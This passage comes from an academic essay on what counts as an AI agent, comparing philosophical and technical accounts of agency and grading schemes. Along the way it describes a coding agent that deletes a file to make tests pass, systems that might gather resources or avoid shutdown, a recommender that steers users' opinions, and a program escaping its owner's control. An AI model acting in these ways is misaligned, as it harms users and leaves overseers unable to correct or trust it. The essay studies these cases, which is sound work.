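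Other cognitive accounts break agency into several abilities. One that Kenton and colleagues discuss requires self-awareness, planning, choosing plans for their consequences, concern for large-scale effects, coherence and flexibility. They note that this account describes a much stronger kind of agent than their own definition does, and that each ability is open to interpretation.

If agency is made of parts, a system can have some of them without others. An agent needs a goal, an awareness of its situation, a way to make plans and the means to carry them out, but different people or systems can supply these. A driver chooses the destination and turns the wheel, while a navigation app plans the route. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. Similarly, a travel assistant could be a planner with a traveller's goal written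 into its instructions.

Very capable AI planners with no desires of their own are therefore at least conceivable. People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But training a system to plan well in general might also give it aims that distort its plans. Whether it does depends on how training works, which can't be settled by dividing agency into its components. That division does reveal a gap in the behavioural tests, which can show that the traveller and her assistant together have a goal without showing which of them has it.

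### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices that an observer has to make first. They take four conditions for agency, mostly from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each requires such a choice.

**An agent has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr described how a stick in a person's hand can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we can count a coding agent as the language model alone or include its scaffold. But this may only show that we have to specify which thing we mean. A suitcase's weight also depends on whether we include its contents, and that doesn't make weight subjective. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary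 might be a special case and say that their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

Barandiaran and colleagues would also object that a real agent draws its own boundary. According to Ohmura and colleagues, Barandiaran's group reasoned that if an agent needed another agent to draw its boundary, the second would need a third, and so on forever. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly bases goals on an organism's own organisation, which tends to keep it alive. This objection works well for a wasp, which maintains its body whether or not anyone is watching, but it is much less clear what boundary a program maintains.

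**An agent is the source of its actions.** A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Testing for this in a causal model requires choosing which variables to include, and Abel and colleagues point out that different choices can change whether something counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own method. For instance, if a model leaves out a real decision, the method will label that decision's effects as decisions. That looks more like a mistake, which adding the missing variable would correct, than an equally good choice of variables.

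**An agent has a goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always asks for 20 degrees fits the goal of asking for 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. So we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. But some principles are clearly better than others. MEG, for example, gives a score of zero to a goal that is indifferent between all outcomes, because such a goal predicts nothing. People can still disagree about whether to prefer the simplest goal, the most predictive one or some balance of simplicity and predictive power.

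A definition that requires an agent to adapt should say what the agent adapts to. Otherwise, a program that always gives the same answer to the same question is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if we look only at the rule it follows. A thermostat adapts to the temperature but not to a change of heater, and this is true for every observer.

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that people must make choices before they can say whether something is an agent. Their further claim that these choices are arbitrary is much weaker. They offer no formal proof and no rule for choosing a frame, though they suggest that predictive power might provide one. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, takes a middle position, that agents are real relative to a perspective other than an outside observer's.

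Anyone who says that a system has a goal should state the frame, including where the system ends, which outcomes they measured and what they compared the goal with. The exact definition by delegated tasks similarly requires a principal, a class of tasks, a success rate and an amount of supervision.

### Measuring agency with active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a model of the world, prefers some observations to others, and chooses actions that should lead to the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using it to compare kinds of agency, much as psychiatrists use computer models to compare patterns of symptoms. They say an agent's actions must come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable by those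 internal states.

What they actually measure is empowerment, the amount of control that a system has over what it will observe next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the system's action *A* and its next observation *O*:

Empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>; *O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

If three actions lead to three different observations, the system's empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, its empowerment is zero.

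Wilson and colleagues calculated this for one simulated agent in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals which side has cheese and which has an electric shock. At the start, left and right are equivalent as far as the agent knows, because each gives an even chance of cheese or a shock. It effectively has two actions, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once it enters either side, it must stay there, so going left or right immediately reduces its empowerment to 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits.

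They describe these as low, intermediate and high agency. The calculation shows that learning about the world can increase an agent's control over it. But the same agent gets all three scores depending on where it is, so the measure seems to describe a situation as much as a kind of system. The score also depends on how the researcher divides up observations. In a standard software version of the maze, with 24 combinations of position, reward and context, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. And if they calculate empowerment using only the actions the agent would choose, an agent that strongly prefers cheese always scores zero, because it always does the same thing.

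Wilson and colleagues conclude that physical constraints are the only way to control agents with no empowerment, and that governing highly empowered ones requires changing their preferences. They tested one simulated maze and no deployed AI systems, which can't support that conclusion. A prisoner in a locked cell has very little empowerment but can still be persuaded, and a lock would also restrain an agent that was highly empowered a moment earlier.

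### Goals that nobody delegated

These definitions appeal to alignment researchers because they can reveal goals that nobody gave a system. Unlike the definition by delegated tasks, which starts with what a principal wants, MEG and the causal tests start with what the system does, so they also apply when the principal doesn't know what the system is pursuing or has lost control of it. Kenton and colleagues are concerned about systems that pursue their goals competently in circumstances their designers didn't foresee. Such systems may also try to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, because both are useful for many goals.

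A program that recommends videos to get clicks can do so by pushing people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to prevent this by rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that the proposal can fail if engineers built the model from past users' data, because the model then reflects how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people started to react differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the program is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the designers meant to prevent that.

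MacDermott and colleagues show how to look for such a goal without knowing exactly what it is. An investigator chooses some outcomes, such as users' opinions, and calculates how well any goal concerning them could predict the program's choices. They also prove that if a system affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier one. An investigator who suspects a plan for next week can therefore look for evidence of it in tomorrow's outcomes. But the investigator still has to choose the right outcomes to measure, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong ones.

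### What these tests make of the six cases

The tests differ most on the thermostat. Comparing it with a device leaves it on the borderline, while MEG gives it a perfect score for keeping the room at the right temperature. The causal definition excludes it unless we include its designers in the analysis.

AlphaGo is clearly an agent in Dennett's sense. But its trained network would keep playing for the old objective if someone changed the rules without retraining it, so under the causal definition the agent is the training process.

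Whether **the chatbot with no tools** counts as an agent depends on which outcomes we consider. Its goal-directedness towards its own text is uninformative, but we could ask whether its answers steer people towards some decision. It might also pass the causal test without retraining, because a good chatbot will write a shorter letter if the traveller mentions that her airline reads only complaints under 100 words.

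**The travel assistant** probably passes every test. The goal of reaching Madrid by two o'clock predicts its choices far better than a list of its calculations would. If someone tells it that the "hold seat" button now charges the card, it should stop using the button to reserve seats the traveller may not want. These tests don't show whether the goal is the traveller's or the airline's. To find out, we could change the airline's commission and see whether the bookings change.

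**The wasp** fits this definition as long as nobody interferes. The goal of stocking its nest explains its normal behaviour well, and no principal has to be involved. But when an entomologist keeps moving its prey, the sphex rechecks its burrow each time, which is easier to predict from a fixed routine than from a goal. By the causal definition, evolution and the wasp together are a better candidate for an agent than that wasp alone.

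**The coding agent that oversteps** counts as an agent under this definition because the goal of passing the programmer's tests predicts its behaviour well. That doesn't settle whether it deleted the file on purpose, but an experiment could help. The programmer could run the same task on copies of the project, varying whether deleting the file helps the tests to pass. If the agent deletes the file only when that helps, the deletion was a means to its goal. If it deletes the file every time, it may just have a habit of tidying up, or a goal that the programmer hasn't thought to test for.

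## Agency as acting on intentions and reasons

Even if the experiment shows that the coding agent deletes the file only when this helps the tests pass, many philosophers would hesitate to call the deletion an action. They hold that an agent acts on intentions or for reasons, and that a goal might predict a program's behaviour while being only a convenient description of its mechanism.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

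The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reasons people act on are causes of their actions. For example, an employee who stays late at the office may want both to impress her manager and to avoid the rain. Either desire gives her a reason to stay, but she may have stayed only because of the rain. On Davidson's account, this is true if her desire to keep dry, together with her belief that staying would keep her dry, caused her to stay, while her wish to impress her manager had no effect.

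In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. An action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right mental states are those that make sense of the action from the agent's own point of view.

The theory also covers things people do by accident. If a man turns on a light and alerts a burglar he didn't know was there, he turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally. Davidson treated these as one event under two descriptions. The event counts as an action because it is intentional under one of those descriptions.

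Most philosophers of action now agree with Michael Bratman that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief, which is how Davidson first understood it. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Bratman sees an intention as a commitment that limits what the agent later considers. A traveller can want to visit both Madrid and Lisbon, but once she intends to be in Madrid on Tuesday, she stops looking at flights to Lisbon for that day.

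The hardest problem for the standard theory is explaining what "in the right way" means. Davidson himself described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand opens. The right mental state has caused the right movement, yet he hasn't let go of the rope on purpose. In another case, a nephew on his way to kill his uncle for the inheritance runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle.

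The nephew's case is easier because he got the result he intended, but not in the way he planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* reports no standard solution for the climber. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that a real action is sensitive to the intention behind it. If the climber had intended to loosen only two fingers, his whole hand would probably have opened anyway. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) recommends replacing causal theories with Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing for a minute, but she is guiding the car because she would correct it if it drifted.

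Software can produce cases like the nephew's. A coding agent might plan to fix a bug by rewriting one function, but get a file path wrong and delete a different file that happened to be causing the bug. The tests would then pass. A programmer who checked only the result would think the plan had worked, and might trust the agent with a similar task.

### Which desires are one's own?

An addict can want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. If he gives in, he takes the drug intentionally, but in a sense he hasn't done what he really wanted. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other agents because they have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act.

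Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still just a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants any more than her other desires do. For example, someone whose oppressive upbringing taught her that she exists to serve others may fully endorse her desire to obey, but many philosophers would still doubt that the desire is her own.

David Velleman thought that cases of unwanted desires revealed a flaw in the standard theory. He argued that if a person can disown any of the motives that cause an action, those motives don't amount to the person taking part in it. He looked for a motive that nobody can disown and suggested the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could fill the agent's role, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. In his view, an addict who acts on an unwanted desire still takes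 part in the action, but in a defective way.

Mele's reply is convincing. Frankfurt described something important about people, but an agent can lack it. A program that never reflects on its own goals might therefore be an agent without being a person.

### Agency in living things

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed an account of "minimal agency" that does not require an agent to have beliefs, or desires about its own desires. A wasp presumably has no such desires and may not have beliefs either. On this account, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms of its own. In a living thing, the norms come from what it needs to stay alive.

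A bacterium can swim towards food without representing the food as a goal. Food is good for the bacterium because it will die without any, and this is true whether or not anyone observes it. The account therefore explains both how a simple organism can have a goal and why the goal belongs to the organism.

Barandiaran and his colleagues thought that artificial systems fell well short of this. Facal reports that at the IVADO symposium in May 2026, Barandiaran described current AI as possibly a form of intelligence without agency, because language models don't maintain themselves and nothing matters to them.

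Louis Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems already meet all three conditions: they are distinct from their surroundings, they use computing resources to change them, and they pursue goals such as reducing error. But his summary of the account requires a system to generate its own norms, and programmers supplied the goals he cites, so those goals don't meet that condition.

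People who act against their own survival are a harder case for the account. Someone on hunger strike puts a political aim ahead of what her body needs, and she is surely no less an agent than a bacterium. A defender could say that humans also acquire norms from habits and social life. But if norms can come from those sources, the defender needs a further argument to show that a program couldn't acquire them through training.

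### Groups as agents

Companies are also artificial, and people routinely say that companies want and decide things. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can be literally true. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a rival only if the price is fair and regulators will approve.

| Director | Is the price fair? | Will regulators approve? | Should we buy? |
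|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. To act rationally, the company has to overrule a majority on at least one question. For example, it might vote on the price and the regulators, then use those answers to decide whether to buy the rival. It would then buy the rival even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. So we can't always find out what a rational group thinks by counting its members' views on the same question.

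List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds that economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that choose between options. He also considers the objection that companies are puppets of outside forces, and cites Kendy Hess's reply that they act from their own mechanisms for responding to reasons. The reply works for a large company with settled procedures, but not for a shell company whose only owner makes every decision, because that company has no view that could differ from hers.

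If groups can be agents, an agent doesn't need a brain or a body of its own. But a company's beliefs and desires depend on members who already have beliefs and desires themselves. A program has no such members, so the comparison with groups doesn't show that software could have beliefs by itself.

### Agency as a relation between people

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular situations. They think it is a mistake to look for agency inside an individual. Some languages make attributions of agency easier to observe. Samoan grammar, for example, can give clues to whether a speaker sees someone as having made something happen.

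Timaite and Castelle adopt an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and can treat it as something one had a right or a duty to do. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research with this account. All six included control, but only Castelfranchi's included any accountability, as an expectation that an agent will return a favour.

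Timaite and Castelle conclude that AI agents don't yet have agency in the full social sense. Their own test is whether we would give an AI agent a gift and expect something in return, an idea that sounds absurd to most people. They also reject the sociologist Bruno Latour's much looser view that anything that makes a difference, even a hammer, is an actor. If people describe machines as actors too readily, the companies that build them may find it easier to avoid blame.

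The relational view has trouble with people whom others wrongly refuse to treat as agents. Slaveholders often regarded the people they enslaved as property, but those people made plans, resisted and escaped. A definition of agency should let us say that the slaveholders were mistaken about them. Timaite and Castelle could reply that enslaved people held one another to account, but a castaway with no company can still build a raft for a reason. The relational view therefore explains who gets treated as an agent better than who is one. It is more useful for understanding delegation, since nobody can act on another's behalf without standing in some relation to them.

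### Can software meet the conditions?

Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* distinguishes architectural tests of agency from behavioural ones. In an architectural test, one identifies what inside clear examples of agents makes action possible, then checks whether the system has something similar. Davidson's and Barandiaran's theories both lead to architectural tests. Behavioural tests, such as Turing's imitation game or the intentional stance, are based only on what a system does.

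Architectural tests may reject a system just because its design is unfamiliar, while behavioural tests may accept too many systems, since people attribute motives even to moving triangles and circles in a film. Wong concludes that we need both. If researchers discovered that nothing inside a system could support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however much it behaved like one.

The evidence can conflict, as it does for ChatGPT. In an experiment Wong cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Wong thought researchers remained doubtful partly because such systems did badly on puzzles testing abstraction and reasoning. That reason is out of date, because later models do much better on these puzzles. Wong's other reason, that we don't understand well how the architecture produces these abilities, doesn't depend on test scores.

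**The case for agency.** List argues that an AI system can have free will in a modest, practical sense if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

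List takes the usefulness of describing a system as an agent to be evidence that it is one. Language models sometimes give inconsistent answers, which suggests that they lack stable beliefs. List responds with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that an accurate picture of the world helps a model predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product.

List argues that whether a computer running a deterministic program ever has alternatives depends on the level of description. A travel assistant can do only one thing next given the exact state of its circuits, but it could book either the 6:30 or the 7:40 given only what it believes and wants. He thinks the description in terms of beliefs and goals is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as in machines.

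The goal of arriving by two causally controls the booking only if the assistant wouldn't have booked the 6:30 without that goal, and would book it again with the same goal in similar circumstances. If both are true, the goal explains the booking better than any list of the assistant's electrical states, most of which could have been different without changing which flight it booked.

Under these conditions, List excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain their behavior equally well without mentioning choice. Some people object that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List replies that such a system could be an agent while it is working and dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal.

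The weakest part of his case is the evidence for beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models genuinely have the intentionality we attribute to them. Finding out whether they do is hard for the same reason as with the mouse that always missed the cheese. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes.

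In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that AI systems stay within objectives people programmed into them, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

They also deny that these systems are autonomous. In their sense, an autonomous agent sets its own goals, chooses among worthwhile options and can revise its values, which is more than acting without direction. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who has a choice but hardly directs his own life, because he can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

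For support, they cite Luciano Floridi's description of language models as "agency without intelligence", but his view supports only part of their case because he grants these models agency and denies them understanding. His description is nearly the reverse of Barandiaran's "intelligence without agency". Floridi's standard, from earlier work with Jeff Sanders, required an agent to interact with its environment, act without constant direction and adapt, whereas Barandiaran's requires that something be at stake for the agent.

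Formosa and colleagues also say that language models can't learn from experience as they go. This describes a model on its own better than one whose scaffold stores notes and results for later use. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agents as systems that things can be "up to". For example, it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They also require an agent's actions to depend on what it has learned as an individual. They judged that the language models of 2024 didn't qualify, but thought that combining a model with lasting memory and tools might be a way to achieve artificial agency. Many current AI agents have both, but storing notes doesn't guarantee that anything is up to the system.

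### Where the goals come from

The sceptics' central argument is about the origin of goals. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made a version of it at the IVADO symposium, and Formosa and colleagues rely on one too. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system's goals come from outside it.
2. A goal that comes from outside a system isn't the system's own.
3. An agent must have goals of its own.
4. So AI systems aren't agents.

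An accountant preparing her employer's tax return makes a good comparison, since she didn't choose that goal either.

Many of an AI system's goals come from outside it, supplied by users and developers, but "pre-programmed" is misleading for a system that learns. Developers choose what to reward in training, and the resulting system may pursue something else, as the video recommender does when it influences its users' opinions against its designers' wishes. A sceptic can reply that this goal still came from outside, through the training process. But if "outside" includes every cause that a system didn't control, the accountant's goals come from outside too, since her employer gave her the tax return and much of her ambition came from her genes and upbringing.

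**Can a goal from outside become one's own?** The accountant makes the tax return her own goal by taking it on. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and society. List similarly points out that judges don't ask whether defendants controlled how their own characters formed.

Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they can't critically revise. The comparison works against part of their argument, because we don't doubt that such people are agents, even though we may doubt that they are fully autonomous.

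A sceptic's better reply is that the accountant has a reason to take on her employer's goal. She wants her salary, she can weigh the job against the rest of her life, and she can resign. As far as anyone can tell, the travel assistant differs from her in having no other aim that it serves by helping the traveller.

On the standard theory, an agent doesn't need goals of its own in that sense. States such as aims and beliefs must cause the action, but it makes no difference where they originally came from. The accountant's private aims explain why she took the job, but to explain why she entered a particular figure in a particular box, we need only her aim of completing the return and her belief about where the figure goes. Frankfurt, Barandiaran and the theorists of autonomy require more because they are interested in persons, living things or self-government.

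The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's AI systems govern themselves, but a much weaker reason to deny that they act. Whether they act in Davidson's sense depends on whether they have real beliefs and intentions, and the origin of their goals doesn't settle that.

### What a delegate needs

A wasp can achieve a gardener's goal without knowing she exists, so achieving a result for someone doesn't require intending to. But adopting the gardener's goal, in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, requires the delegate to drop it when she does. An accountant who has adopted her employer's goal would stop work on a tax return if her employer told her that another firm had already filed it.

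Engineers can build something that plays this role. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches beliefs to a system's memory and record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls. The surrounding software has to commit to a plan, monitor it, and revise or drop it when conditions change. The traveller can test this by cancelling her trip halfway through the search. If the assistant stops looking for flights, its plan depends on her goal, as delegation requires.

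Some philosophers would say that these are intentions in name only. John Searle, for instance, thought that a program's states have meaning only because people give it to them. Wong discusses a related view from Pär Ågerfalk, who describes digital agency as machines acting autonomously "but on behalf of humans". On this view, the machine's agency depends on ours. Wong observes that even a dependent agent can act. For most delegated tasks, it is enough that the plan plays the right role, whatever we decide about its meaning.

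Acting for someone doesn't require accepting the task, either. The accountant agreed to her job but not to each tax return, and she still acts for her employer when she prepares one she would rather refuse. A conscript who carries a message acts for an army he never agreed to join.

Accepting a task creates an obligation that others can hold the delegate to. Calderonio argued that programs can't accept tasks because they can't refuse to start. Many chatbots do refuse some requests, but the ability to refuse isn't enough to make an acceptance binding. If the travel assistant says it will book the flight and then doesn't, the traveller gains little by holding it to its word, so she will complain to the company that runs it. A program can act on her behalf without being bound to her, as long as she doesn't mistake its reply for a promise that someone is accountable for keeping.

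### How the six cases come out

In the table, "disputed" means that the answer depends on whether the system has real beliefs and desires.

| Case | Standard theory | Second-order desires | Minimal agency | List's conditions | Others hold it accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Disputed | No | No | Perhaps, during a game | No |
| Chatbot with no tools | Disputed | No good evidence | No | Perhaps, while answering | Sometimes, informally |
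| Travel assistant | Disputed | No good evidence | No | Probably | Sometimes, informally |
| Wasp | Disputed | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Coding agent that oversteps | Disputed | No good evidence | No | Probably | Sometimes, informally |

AlphaGo is a better candidate for agency than List's simple chess computer because its network is so complicated that describing its mechanism isn't much use. Its choices are still very narrow, since it can't decide to do anything except play Go.

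The chatbot is harder to judge than the travel assistant because nearly everything it does is talk. If the chatbot contradicts itself, it has no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. If the travel assistant praises one flight and books another, we can compare its choice with what it said.

The wasp is the only clear example of minimal agency among the six. Davidson would have denied that it acts intentionally, because he thought beliefs and desires require language. The language requirement once excluded machines too, but it less obviously excludes a system that can discuss its plans.

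For the coding agent, Wong would first ask whether the system can act at all, and only then whether the deletion was an action. If it can act, it resembles the man who turned on the light, in that it deleted the file intentionally but, assuming it didn't know about the other program, broke that program unintentionally. If it can't act, the only action was the programmer's request, and the deletion was an effect of that request.

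## Criteria and scales for grading agents

Almost every definition so far leaves at least one of the six cases "doubtful" or "disputed". The chatbot with no tools is the hardest to classify. It can pursue a user's goal through a long conversation but can't buy a ticket, while a robot vacuum cleaner changes its surroundings every day but can't discuss anything. Some researchers therefore grade how much of an agent a system is, usually on several scales at once, instead of asking whether it is one.

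In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI found no clear line between agents and a language model such as GPT-4. They proposed measuring a system's "agenticness", meaning how well it can adapt while pursuing complex goals in complex environments with little supervision.

Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) also treat agency as a matter of degree in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, which followed a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In one of their examples, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker is less agentic than a program that wins a staged hacking contest alone, and a program that breaks into a real network after one instruction is more agentic than either. A yes-or-no definition would have to group the contest winner with one of the other two, although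 a security team needs to know how it differs from both.

### A diluted word

A drawback of grading agency is that nearly anything can count as slightly agentic. Brinnae Bent argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that "agent" had already become too vague for research. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference. One used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that made medical decisions, and the other for systems that learned tasks such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Their methods had so little in common that a test for one kind of agent would reveal almost nothing about the other.

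According to Bent, benchmark builders test for whatever they assume an agent is, which makes results hard to compare or reproduce. Journalists and legislators then pick up the confusion. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

These examples show that "agent" is ambiguous, but not how much harm the ambiguity does. Bent cites no experiment that failed because someone misunderstood the word, and accepts that researchers may be able to distinguish its several meanings. The worry about policy is more serious, because a loose definition is much harder to correct once it is in law.

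Bent's remedy is to grade only systems that meet three minimum requirements. These systems get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions.

### Six sets of criteria

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung also proposes five dimensions, but includes the philosophers' idea of acting for reasons. Bent and Dung both draw on a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues about the harms of increasingly agentic systems. Chai and Railton list seven capacities and picture each agent as a point in a seven-dimensional space.

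| Source | Criteria | Where it draws a line |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Four, including directness of impact and long-term planning | Nowhere |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Nowhere |
| Toner and colleagues | Goal complexity, environment complexity, independent planning and adaptation, direct action | Nowhere |
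| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | An agent needs at least minimal goal-directedness |
| Bent | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | An agent must have a lasting effect on its environment, plan towards goals that adapt, and keep track of its environment's state |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | No sharp line, and a "smart" robot vacuum is a low-level agent |

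The lists are less alike than they look, because they use the same words for different things. Bent treats autonomy largely as the ability to cope with errors without help. For Dung, a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without a prompt, and high autonomy if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. A travel assistant that recovers well from a failed payment but never acts until asked would do well by Bent's standard and badly by Dung's.

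To score on Dung's fifth dimension, a system needs beliefs, and Dung suggests that it may also need to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have beliefs, would give the travel assistant a zero on this dimension but could still grade it on the other four. She and an engineer arguing about intentions would then disagree about one score instead of about whether the assistant is an agent. A philosopher who thinks that intentions are essential to agency won't accept this, since for her a system that scores zero on that dimension is not an agent.

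### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) presents the most detailed of these schemes. It compares seven definitions from computer science and extracts four properties, which are autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). Each property has levels from 0 to 5, and a system's four scores make up its agentic profile.

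Three of the scales are simple lists of levels:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
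| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing the others | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human thought |
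| 5 | Does every task with no oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task that people can |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. They set out to describe AI agents in general, and their definition doesn't require that anyone has given the agent a task. But their autonomy levels describe which tasks a system does and how closely a principal oversees it, so they are levels of delegation. Oddly, a wasp seems to get the maximum score by default, because it has no principal to oversee it. A program that has escaped its owner's control seems to get the maximum too, which is useful because the definition by delegated tasks doesn't count such a program as an agent at all.

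### How the efficacy scale works

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated one, the system affects the real world only through people who read and act on its output. In a physical one, the system handles objects directly, and the results can't simply be undone.

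| Environment | Only observes | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A warehouse robot that can only nudge parcels into line on a conveyor belt has minor impact, because its effects are small, local and usually temporary. Its environment is physical, because it touches real objects without anyone's help. These two ratings meet in cell E.3. If we number the three environments and the three levels of impact above observation from 1 to 3 each, every nonzero score is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. The robot's score is therefore 3 + 1 − 1 = 3.

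A program with nearly total control of a simulated city also scores E.3 by the same sum, although it can't hurt anyone and the robot could break someone's finger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rough guide for use in advance, and expect people to adjust the weights for particular uses or add factors such as speed and reversibility.

They also suggest measuring impact by empowerment, as Wilson and colleagues did for agency. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would call anything above 0 but below 0.33 minor, anything from 0.33 up to 0.67 intermediate, and the rest comprehensive. One difficulty is that the same agent's rating can change as it moves. In the simulated maze from Wilson and colleagues' study, the agent would go from intermediate to comprehensive to observation-only in two moves, because its empowerment divided by its maximum is 0.63 at the start, 1 after it visits the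 cue, and 0 once it enters a side.

The three environments (simulated, mediated and physical) also leave out the internet, where most current AI agents work. When a travel assistant pays for a ticket online, no person has to interpret or carry out its decision, so the environment isn't mediated as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it. It isn't physical either, because the assistant doesn't handle any objects, and it isn't simulated, because the traveller's card is really charged. Toner and colleagues make the related point that a program managing a shop's stock might act only on the internet, but could hire people there and order goods to a real address.

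### Can an observer be an agent?

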